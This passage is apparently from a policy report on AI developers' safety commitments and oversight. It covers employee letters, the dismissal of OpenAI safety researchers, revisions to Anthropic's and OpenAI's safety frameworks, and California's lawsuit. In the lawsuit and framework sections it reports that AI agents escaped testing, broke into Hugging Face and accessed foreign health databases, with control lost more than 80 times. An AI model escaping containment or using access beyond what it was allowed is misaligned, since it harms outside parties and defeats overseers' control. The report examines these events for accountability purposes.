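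The letter's reasoning closely matches the commitment problem. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quoted its claim that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, strengthen oversight and develop security measures. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the technical or legal means to slow everyone at once. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. Binding rivals to slow down together would reduce G in the earlier inequality.

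The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) endorsed the letter and pointed out that it only called for preparing mechanisms that governments might use later. Fortune (2026) described its wording as careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political setting. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting some of the most capable models, with few published rules. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own.

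Those restrictions show that the government could already hold up a release when it wanted to. The letter called for a more ambitious but less definite measure, an international system that might take years to build. It named no agency to do the work, set no deadline and made no request that an official could grant or refuse. No government reply has come to light, nor any sign that a department took up the proposal. The White House Accord of September dealt with developers' own controls and outside checks on them, not with an international system.

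The letter had more effect on what executives said. By 30 July Sam Altman had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust to new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He was reacting to the break-in at least as much as to the letter. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, Altman and Dario Amodei both endorsed the idea of pacing. Within two months the chief executives had adopted their employees' word, but the mechanism the employees wanted still did not exist.

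Competitive pressure explains why people who run AI laboratories turned to Washington for an international agreement, but not why the signers didn't promise in the letter that their own companies would slow down if the others did. Such a promise would have required nothing of them until somebody accepted the offer.

### Three dismissed researchers write to OpenAI's oversight bodies

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Korbak as the company's technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had coined the term "pacing". The following week, the three sent a four-page letter to the bodies they considered responsible for safety oversight: the Safety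 and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group (which consists of OpenAI managers) and the Mission Advisory Council. They made the letter public on 8 October.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recommended that OpenAI keep Altman's promise of "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. They also recommended that OpenAI preserve the monitorability of its models, which is people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the working notes it writes before it answers. Finally, they recommended that OpenAI keep an open culture between its researchers and outside safety groups, with clear rules for how employees may work with those groups.

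#### What the researchers and the company say

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Security staff called in several employees, including these three, asked to see their phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

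All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because of how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni had been trying to persuade developers not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said he had permission to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak, which Greenblatt denies.

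Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, its technical staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.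 She said the company did not object to Wang's access to the mailbox in itself.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. A company often has legal and ethical reasons not to discuss why it dismissed somebody, and a leak of model designs would be serious. But OpenAI has not named the information it says the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot weigh the charge and the three cannot answer it. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier OpenAI researcher, also says the company dismissed him on a pretext, in his case after he took security concerns to the board. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that the three were dismissed on a pretext.

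#### Who answered the letter

On 7 October an OpenAI research leader, whom the company did not name, told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Two days later the company published a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They defended the dismissals, promised contracts with outside assessors within weeks, and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

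None of the three bodies that the researchers addressed is known to have replied. Members of the Safety and Security Committee could ask management for an explanation and may have done so in private, but nobody has said that they did. The researchers had appealed to the people who oversee management, but the public answer came from management, which defended its own decision.

As Mowshowitz observed, OpenAI would have declared its support for such recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, since no company would announce that it opposed an open culture. Wang responded, "Let's see how that pans out". By late November there was some evidence to compare with each recommendation.

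- **Outside evaluators.** OpenAI kept working with METR, so the researchers' specific fear did not come true. But the pilot programme announced on 16 November gave assessors much less than an employee's access. All three researchers described it as a retreat from Altman's pledge, according to Mowshowitz's later post, thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- **Monitorability.** The letter said that OpenAI and other developers should not go ahead with changes that make models harder to monitor for as long as safety depends on monitoring. OpenAI replied that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". That agrees with the aim but makes it depend on other companies, and OpenAI did not promise to hold back any design in the meantime.
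- **Contact with outsiders.** The researchers wanted clear rules so that nobody had to guess what was allowed. OpenAI's November protocols do set out rules for conversations with assessors, but they do it by restricting them. Clear rules had been one half of the request and openness the other.

The dismissals may have weakened oversight in a way that no later contract can repair, because employees make a broken promise easier to catch only if they are willing to speak. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and the colleagues have not spoken publicly, either because they are afraid or because they have nothing to say.

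### Who bears the cost of waiting

The table compares the cases. Its fourth column shows what happened to the disputed activity while the petitioners waited for an answer.

| Request | Who handled it | What they could decide | While the answer was pending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | A panel of senior scientists in the bomb project | Advice only | Preparations continued | Plan unchanged |
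| Szilard petition, 1945 | Officials of the bomb project and the War Department | Whether to pass it on | Preparations continued | Not delivered before the attack |
| Samoan petition, 1928 | The Mandates Commission, after the accused government | Advice only | New Zealand ruled as before | Mostly rejected |
| Section 2.206 requests, 2013 to 2016 | NRC staff | Fines, orders and closures | Reactors usually kept running | No orders from 38 requests |
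| Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | An NIH committee advising the director | The director set conditions for grants | Scientists held off the experiments | Rules that held |
| Restructuring letters, 2025 | Two attorneys general | Whether to object and sue | OpenAI could not safely finish its plan | 20 concessions, no refusal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | No known body | Nothing specific to decide | Development continued | Endorsements, no mechanism |
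| Dismissed researchers' letter, 2026 | OpenAI's managers; the committee's part is unknown | The committee can require safeguards | OpenAI carried on | Agreement in words, a narrower pilot |

Formal power does not explain the pattern by itself. The NRC's staff issued no orders in four years of petitions, though they had the power to close a reactor. The NIH committee could only advise, yet its rules governed a whole field. In the two requests that changed most, delay hurt those who wanted to proceed. In 1974 the scientists had stopped the experiments themselves, so anyone who wanted to resume them had a reason to want rules quickly. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general's answer before it could safely complete its restructuring, and every month of delay put an investment at risk. In the other cases delay did almost no harm to the party complained of and sometimes helped it, as when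 a nuclear plant earned money while the staff considered a petition against it.

The route a request takes also matters. Compton forwarded the Franck Report with his objections attached, then sat on the panel that judged its proposal. New Zealand wrote the comments that accompanied complaints against it. OpenAI's research leaders answered a letter about a decision by the company's leadership. All three may have acted in good faith, and all had information the petitioners lacked, but they were also the first to describe the dispute to the people above them. The attorneys general, by contrast, received the campaigners' letters directly and could compare them with what OpenAI said.

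These eight cases are a small and uneven sample. Petitions tend to become famous when they fail dramatically or succeed memorably, while a request that an official quietly granted in a week leaves little record. The requests also differed in difficulty, since asking a government at war to change its plans for a decisive weapon is harder than asking biologists to postpone some experiments. Procedure may therefore not explain why the Franck Report failed and the Berg letter succeeded.

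Even so, the comparison suggests how OpenAI's committee could respond to a letter like the one it received in October. Kolter testified that the committee's requests for more information have delayed models before. It could therefore tell management that it would not finish its next review until it had a written explanation of how staff may speak to outside safety groups and what had changed since September, which would give management a reason to answer soon. Opponents would reasonably object that directors should not use a product launch to reopen a personnel decision, but the committee could leave the three dismissals alone and ask only about the rules, which fall within its authority over safety processes.

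## How commitments are kept, rewritten and dropped

Petitions ask developers for something new, but it should be easier to check whether developers have kept their existing promises. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure this across the industry.

### What compliance scores measure

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models before release, labelling AI-made images, and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if they found evidence in its public documents.

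The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The lower figure fits its other numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest score, each meeting two of the three indicators, so the other two companies that scored can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

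These scores measure disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required a company to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is sensible. Some scores are too generous. Companies scored highest on labelling, at 92%, partly because those with no image or audio models passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The commitments were worded so loosely that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments. The scores also can't show whether a company did anything because of its promise, and the White House had set up no way to monitor that.

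Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published safety frameworks on what companies promise in writing. For oversight by a board committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. For outside review of compliance, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that promises annual external audits, scored highest at 90%. The paper discloses that Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50%. Anthropic's reviewer checks only procedure, so it could confirm that the company wrote a required report but not judge whether the report was right.

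OpenAI's 90% score reflects its committee's authority on paper, and would be the same even if the committee had never delayed a model. The scores also don't reflect that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Rankings depend on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looked beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

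The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are simpler to check, because the companies promised to publish a document, but a company passes this check even if its document says very little. By early 2026, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, by Stelling and colleagues' count. They name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, appear in neither group.

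### Anthropic's pause becomes conditional

A single figure for a company's framework can also hide a change in the company's promises. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the original policy, under which Anthropic's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

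Anthropic kept the part of the policy that it had defined in detail. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes automatic filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters at a reasonable cost. But it had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to describe them once it knew more.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy instead. The table shows how the promise changed across versions, based on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

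| Version | If safeguards were not ready | What rivals' behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
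| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep the existing protections; no general promise to pause | Anthropic adopts the strongest safeguards only if rivals do, or if it is clearly ahead |

A little-noticed footnote was therefore weakening the promise before 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also had a softer rule for the ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic needed them and could not put them in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

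Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The policy defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

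Most races would fall between these cases, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence. Suppose four rivals each have an independent 80% chance of good safeguards. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With eight rivals, it is about 17%.

#### The company's reasons

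Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people take so long that better models are available before they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results were a weak argument for doing so. The US federal government had also become less interested in AI safety rules.

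Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

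Williams and Freund also argue that if admitting a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop, its managers have a reason to read doubtful evidence as showing that it has not. A milder consequence might produce a more honest report. The rewrite alarmed Williams and Freund at first, but they later viewed it more favorably because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an admission to a promise the company would not keep. An older LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had made a similar prediction and called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading in practice.

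Other readers thought the loss was real. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that the old text had set clear conditions for a pause, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had always meant its policy to depend on others. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member preferred responding flexibly over tying the company "to the mast". Schelling thought that kind of binding made a promise credible.

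The disagreement is over what would happen if Anthropic alone stopped, and nobody has tested either side's prediction. If rivals carried on as before, the world would lose a relatively careful developer and gain little. But if a leading company gave up revenue because it thought its own model was too dangerous, governments might take that signal more seriously than a report. Williams and Freund count the loss of that signal among the main drawbacks of the new policy.

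Several developers already judged danger relative to their competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind's third framework allows the company to weigh how much risk it adds compared with competitors. Under such rules, if one company lowers its standards, the others' standards fall too. Promises that depend on rivals can also encourage restraint, because each company may be willing to wait if the rest do. Each company then needs a way to check that the others are waiting, which is one reason to want evaluators who work with more than one developer.

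#### What the board and the trust had to approve

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees its implementation, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could therefore advise against dropping the pause but could not prevent it, and nobody has published what they advised.

The new policy did give the trustees more to do. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report that explains it. This is the closest the trust has come to a veto. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and so decides whether this rule applies, and the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the rule. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), version 3.2 of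 April 2026 also let the trustees request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers, as the anonymous blog thesythesis.ai had reported.

In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. Version 3.4 (July 2026) still had an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

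### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI left its main commitments in place and wrote a separate, narrower set. The main ones are in its Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025. In May 2026 it published the narrower set as a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI risks penalties under the California law if it breaks the newer framework. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two frameworks.

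| Point | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such responsibility |
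| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The last row matters because the narrower framework would largely not have covered the internal model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

A company has an ordinary reason to write two documents, since its lawyers don't want one that can lead to fines to include goals the company might miss. A single document written on that principle could have been weaker than the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also published a separate compliance document in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped following the older framework, but a manager under pressure now has two sets of rules to choose between, and only the weaker set was written with a legal penalty in mind.

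OpenAI has not disclosed whether its Safety and Security Committee approved the second framework. The committee's approval right seems to cover a new framework for managing safety risks, but OpenAI could read that right narrowly and treat the document as a legal filing that changed nothing. The document did not expressly change the committee's authority, so OpenAI probably did not have to notify California's attorney general.

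### Astra reaches a level with no written safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined the Critical level in 2025 but did not describe the safeguards a Critical model would need. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI justified this omission with its plan to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI had not yet done so when it designated Astra as Critical in early September 2026 and prepared to release it.

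OpenAI responded to the threshold by pausing some of its work, promising a revised framework, isolating Astra's testing environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection of its weights. OpenAI could argue that it had kept its commitment, because the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and it had specified some safeguards.

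The timing still weakens the promise. In April 2025, OpenAI could easily have written down a demanding safeguard, because no model was close to needing it. In August 2026, it had a nearly finished model waiting, and every additional requirement meant more delay. The people writing the standard knew which safeguards they already had and how long the others would take. They may have chosen well, but outsiders had no earlier text to check their choice against.

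Anthropic's policy had the same gap, because it never fully defined the safeguards above ASL-3. Anthropic removed the undefined levels before any model reached them, while OpenAI filled the gap when it already had a model waiting. For years, both companies had received credit for promises about the most dangerous models without having decided what those promises would require.

The Safety and Security Committee could have demanded stronger safeguards, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee approved the measures for Astra or the decision to restart its largest training run.

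### The promise of 20% of computing power

Some commitments concern money or equipment, which should make them easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, would lead the team. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

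In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later Fortune reported that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share and that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests. Its sources were about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team. Some may have had grievances, but Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name.

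Three months after the team's leaders left, Sam Altman described the pledge differently, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI told a group of US senators that the promise had always covered the whole company rather than one team. But the 2023 announcement had introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence.

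The new wording could commit OpenAI to more or less than the old. The original pledge was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If it had 100 units then and 1,000 later (invented figures), the original pledge would amount to 20 units, while a fifth of all resources would be 200. But "safety efforts" across a company can include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell the product, whereas the original promise was for research into a problem with no immediate commercial use.

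OpenAI has published no accounts that would let anyone check either version. It named no oversight body when it made the promise, and no published rule required one to approve the change. It formed its first Safety and Security Committee only after the team had gone. People learned of the alleged shortfall only because staff talked. An auditor could have settled the matter with a usage log and an agreed definition of safety work.

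### Telling a correction from a retreat

Developers reply that they should revise their frameworks as evidence comes in. They wrote the first ones when language models mostly held conversations, and today's models use computers and carry out long tasks alone. Freezing the 2023 text would have committed companies to outdated tests. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024 because they could miss new dangers or exaggerate old ones. Revising a commitment openly is also better than breaking it in secret, and companies criticized for every change may decide to promise less.

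Stelling and colleagues accept that a change may reflect learning, but note that outsiders cannot tell without a record of changes and the reasons for them. A practical test is to apply the old and new wording to a decision the company faces now or will face soon. If the old wording would have stopped the company and the new wording lets it proceed, the company should produce evidence that the danger is smaller than it believed, or that the old safeguard did not reduce it. Such evidence would make the change a correction. If the only evidence is that compliance is expensive or slow, or that rivals don't comply, the change is a retreat, even if the company had good reasons for it.

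The table applies this test to several changes, drawing on Anthropic's log and on Stelling and colleagues.

| Change | Was the old wording about to matter? | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: models able to copy themselves and survive unaided no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically | Not clear | Abilities at that level would not require those safeguards | Correction, if the assessment was right |
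| Anthropic, October 2024: time between full rounds of tests rises from three months to six | Yes, it had just missed the limit by three days | Short deadlines produced rushed tests | Probably a correction, though the timing invites doubt |
| Anthropic, May 2025: the ASL-3 security standard no longer covers all sophisticated insiders | Yes, the standard took effect that month | Anthropic called the revision minor | Probably a retreat |
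| xAI, August 2025: specific capability thresholds in the draft disappear from the final framework | Yes, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds | None found | Retreat |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: three named review councils become an "appropriate governance function" | Not clear | None found | Cannot tell |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no general promise to pause | Perhaps soon | Rivals would continue | Retreat, openly explained |

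Timing is an outsider's most useful clue to why a company changed a commitment, because it doesn't depend on what the company says about its motives. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this was becoming hard to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to produce an "affirmative case", which identifies the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and left a higher one, at which the policy only recommends that the industry make a strong safety argument. However, Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered some of what an affirmative case would, and the new policy requires regular risk reports.

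Anthropic could object that the test is unfair because evidence about rivals helps show whether a pause would reduce the total danger from AI. This is a serious argument, and in some circumstances it would be correct. But if every developer makes it by pointing to the others, nobody pauses. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to publish an analysis of competitors whenever it relies on the argument. The analysis would be more useful if an outside reviewer always checked it, but version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

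Somebody also needs to apply the test before the new wording takes effect. A board committee or trust could do so if management had to submit the old text, the new text and the decisions each would affect. Google DeepMind's change from a named council to an unnamed "governance function" shows how easily this check can disappear, because outsiders no longer know which body to ask about a decision.

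### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Companies can also try to hold one another to their promises through a trade association. The American chemical industry did this after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Companies signed principles and agreed to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, operating plants safely and informing nearby communities.

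In the programme's early years the association relied on persuasion and on companies' assessments of their own progress. It did not require outside checks and set no explicit penalties for falling behind. Its supporters expected peer pressure to work, because an accident at one company would damage the reputation of all. But a company that did nothing would enjoy the same improved reputation as the others.

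King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested which of these effects was stronger. They took the toxic chemical emissions that American law required factories to report, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. The companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme sped up its members' improvement, and members' relative performance improved more slowly than that of non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

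The study is limited because companies were not randomly assigned to the programme. Toxic emissions were also only one of the subjects the programme covered, so members may have made progress on others, such as accidents or community relations. Still, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a more negative result, using later data and a method designed to account for which companies chose to join. Factories owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable factories owned by others. In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification of members' management systems.

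The AI industry's nearest equivalent to Responsible Care is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. Its six members took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' ranking. Chemical companies in Responsible Care would probably have done well on a similar ranking, since they had signed the codes and published material about them. King and Lenox could use emissions data instead of these documents because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, such as how often each one released a model before its safeguards were ready.

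## When a promise becomes a legal duty

In the early years of Responsible Care, a chemical company that ignored the program risked little more than its trade association's disapproval. When an outsider can take a company to court, a judge can penalize the company for breaking its promise, which raises L in the earlier inequality, and can order it to hand over documents, which raises p. The company also no longer has the final say on what its promise meant.

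These powers have no effect until someone uses them. Public enforcers have few staff and many possible cases, and they often learn of a breach only after the harm has occurred. A company that expects its promises to be judged in court also has a reason to promise less.

### Who can enforce OpenAI's restructuring agreements

The memorandum on OpenAI's restructuring is a contract between California's attorney general, acting for the people of the state, and OpenAI's nonprofit. A user or employee who thinks OpenAI has broken a term can complain to the attorney general, but probably cannot sue on the contract. A similar problem arose in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974). The federal government had paid several companies to train and hire unemployed people from a poor part of Los Angeles, and residents sued when the companies hired far fewer than promised. California's Supreme Court ruled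 against the residents, reasoning that the government had made the contracts for a public purpose without meaning to give residents a claim of their own, and that the contracts had their own procedure for disputes. OpenAI's memorandum also has a procedure for disputes, which sends them to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could separately sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting its mission, because Delaware law has her represent a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Both officials suggested in 2025 that they would act if necessary. Not For Private Gain's *November update* quoted Jennings as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

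The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, but a judge could presumably order OpenAI to do what it promised, such as handing over the contract that contains the Safety and Security Committee's approval right. The attorney general also agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate (California Attorney General). If he found that the company had misled his office, he could argue that he was free to object. But investors have since put billions into the new structure, and a judge would be reluctant to take it apart, so the condition is probably more useful as a threat in negotiations than in court.

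Some breaches would also be hard to prove. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) rated three of OpenAI's commitments "potentially noncompliant": that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, that the company give the nonprofit adequate staff and resources, and that most of the company's directors be independent. Counting the nonprofit's staff could settle much of the second. To prove a breach of the first, the attorney general would have to show why directors voted as they did, and any evidence would be in minutes and private messages. He can demand those records, which gives him a large advantage over a campaign group.

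The nonprofit could in theory enforce the company's duties itself, but most of its directors would be taking action against a board they also sit on.

### California's lawsuit over the July break-in

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He served a subpoena on 30 September 2026. On 16 November he sued the company and its nonprofit in San Francisco. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The claims described here are allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them by early December.

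#### The two claims

The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state does not have to show that a particular customer lost money. It can win on the "fraudulent" part by showing that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, so a published safety promise can become evidence against the company.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in environments secure enough to contain them, and ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and "failed to comply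 with its own internal policies". One of those policies was the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a summary that its publisher labels as AI-assisted.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conduct harming a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. California argues that unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighed the testing's social value (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

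Bonta also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not all confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody. The complaint describes others as unauthorised access to software databases and foreign government databases holding health information.

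#### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

California wants the court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, remove the alleged nuisance, and give up any profit it made through the conduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Each penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the total depends on how a judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately. If a judge found that OpenAI had made a hypothetical 20,000 misleading communications and counted them the same way, the maximum would be $50 million for each defendant.

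A court order might matter more than the money. According to the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire, the training pause that OpenAI announced on 25 September ended on 1 October. OpenAI could end that voluntary pause on its own, but it would need the judge's consent to end a court order.

In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

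Bonta disputes the last point. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. A company facing a lawsuit has ordinary reasons to resist broad demands, and nobody outside the case can yet tell whether OpenAI's objections were reasonable. But Bonta evidently thought he needed subpoenas even though the memorandum had already required OpenAI to give his office "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings.

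#### How strong the claims look

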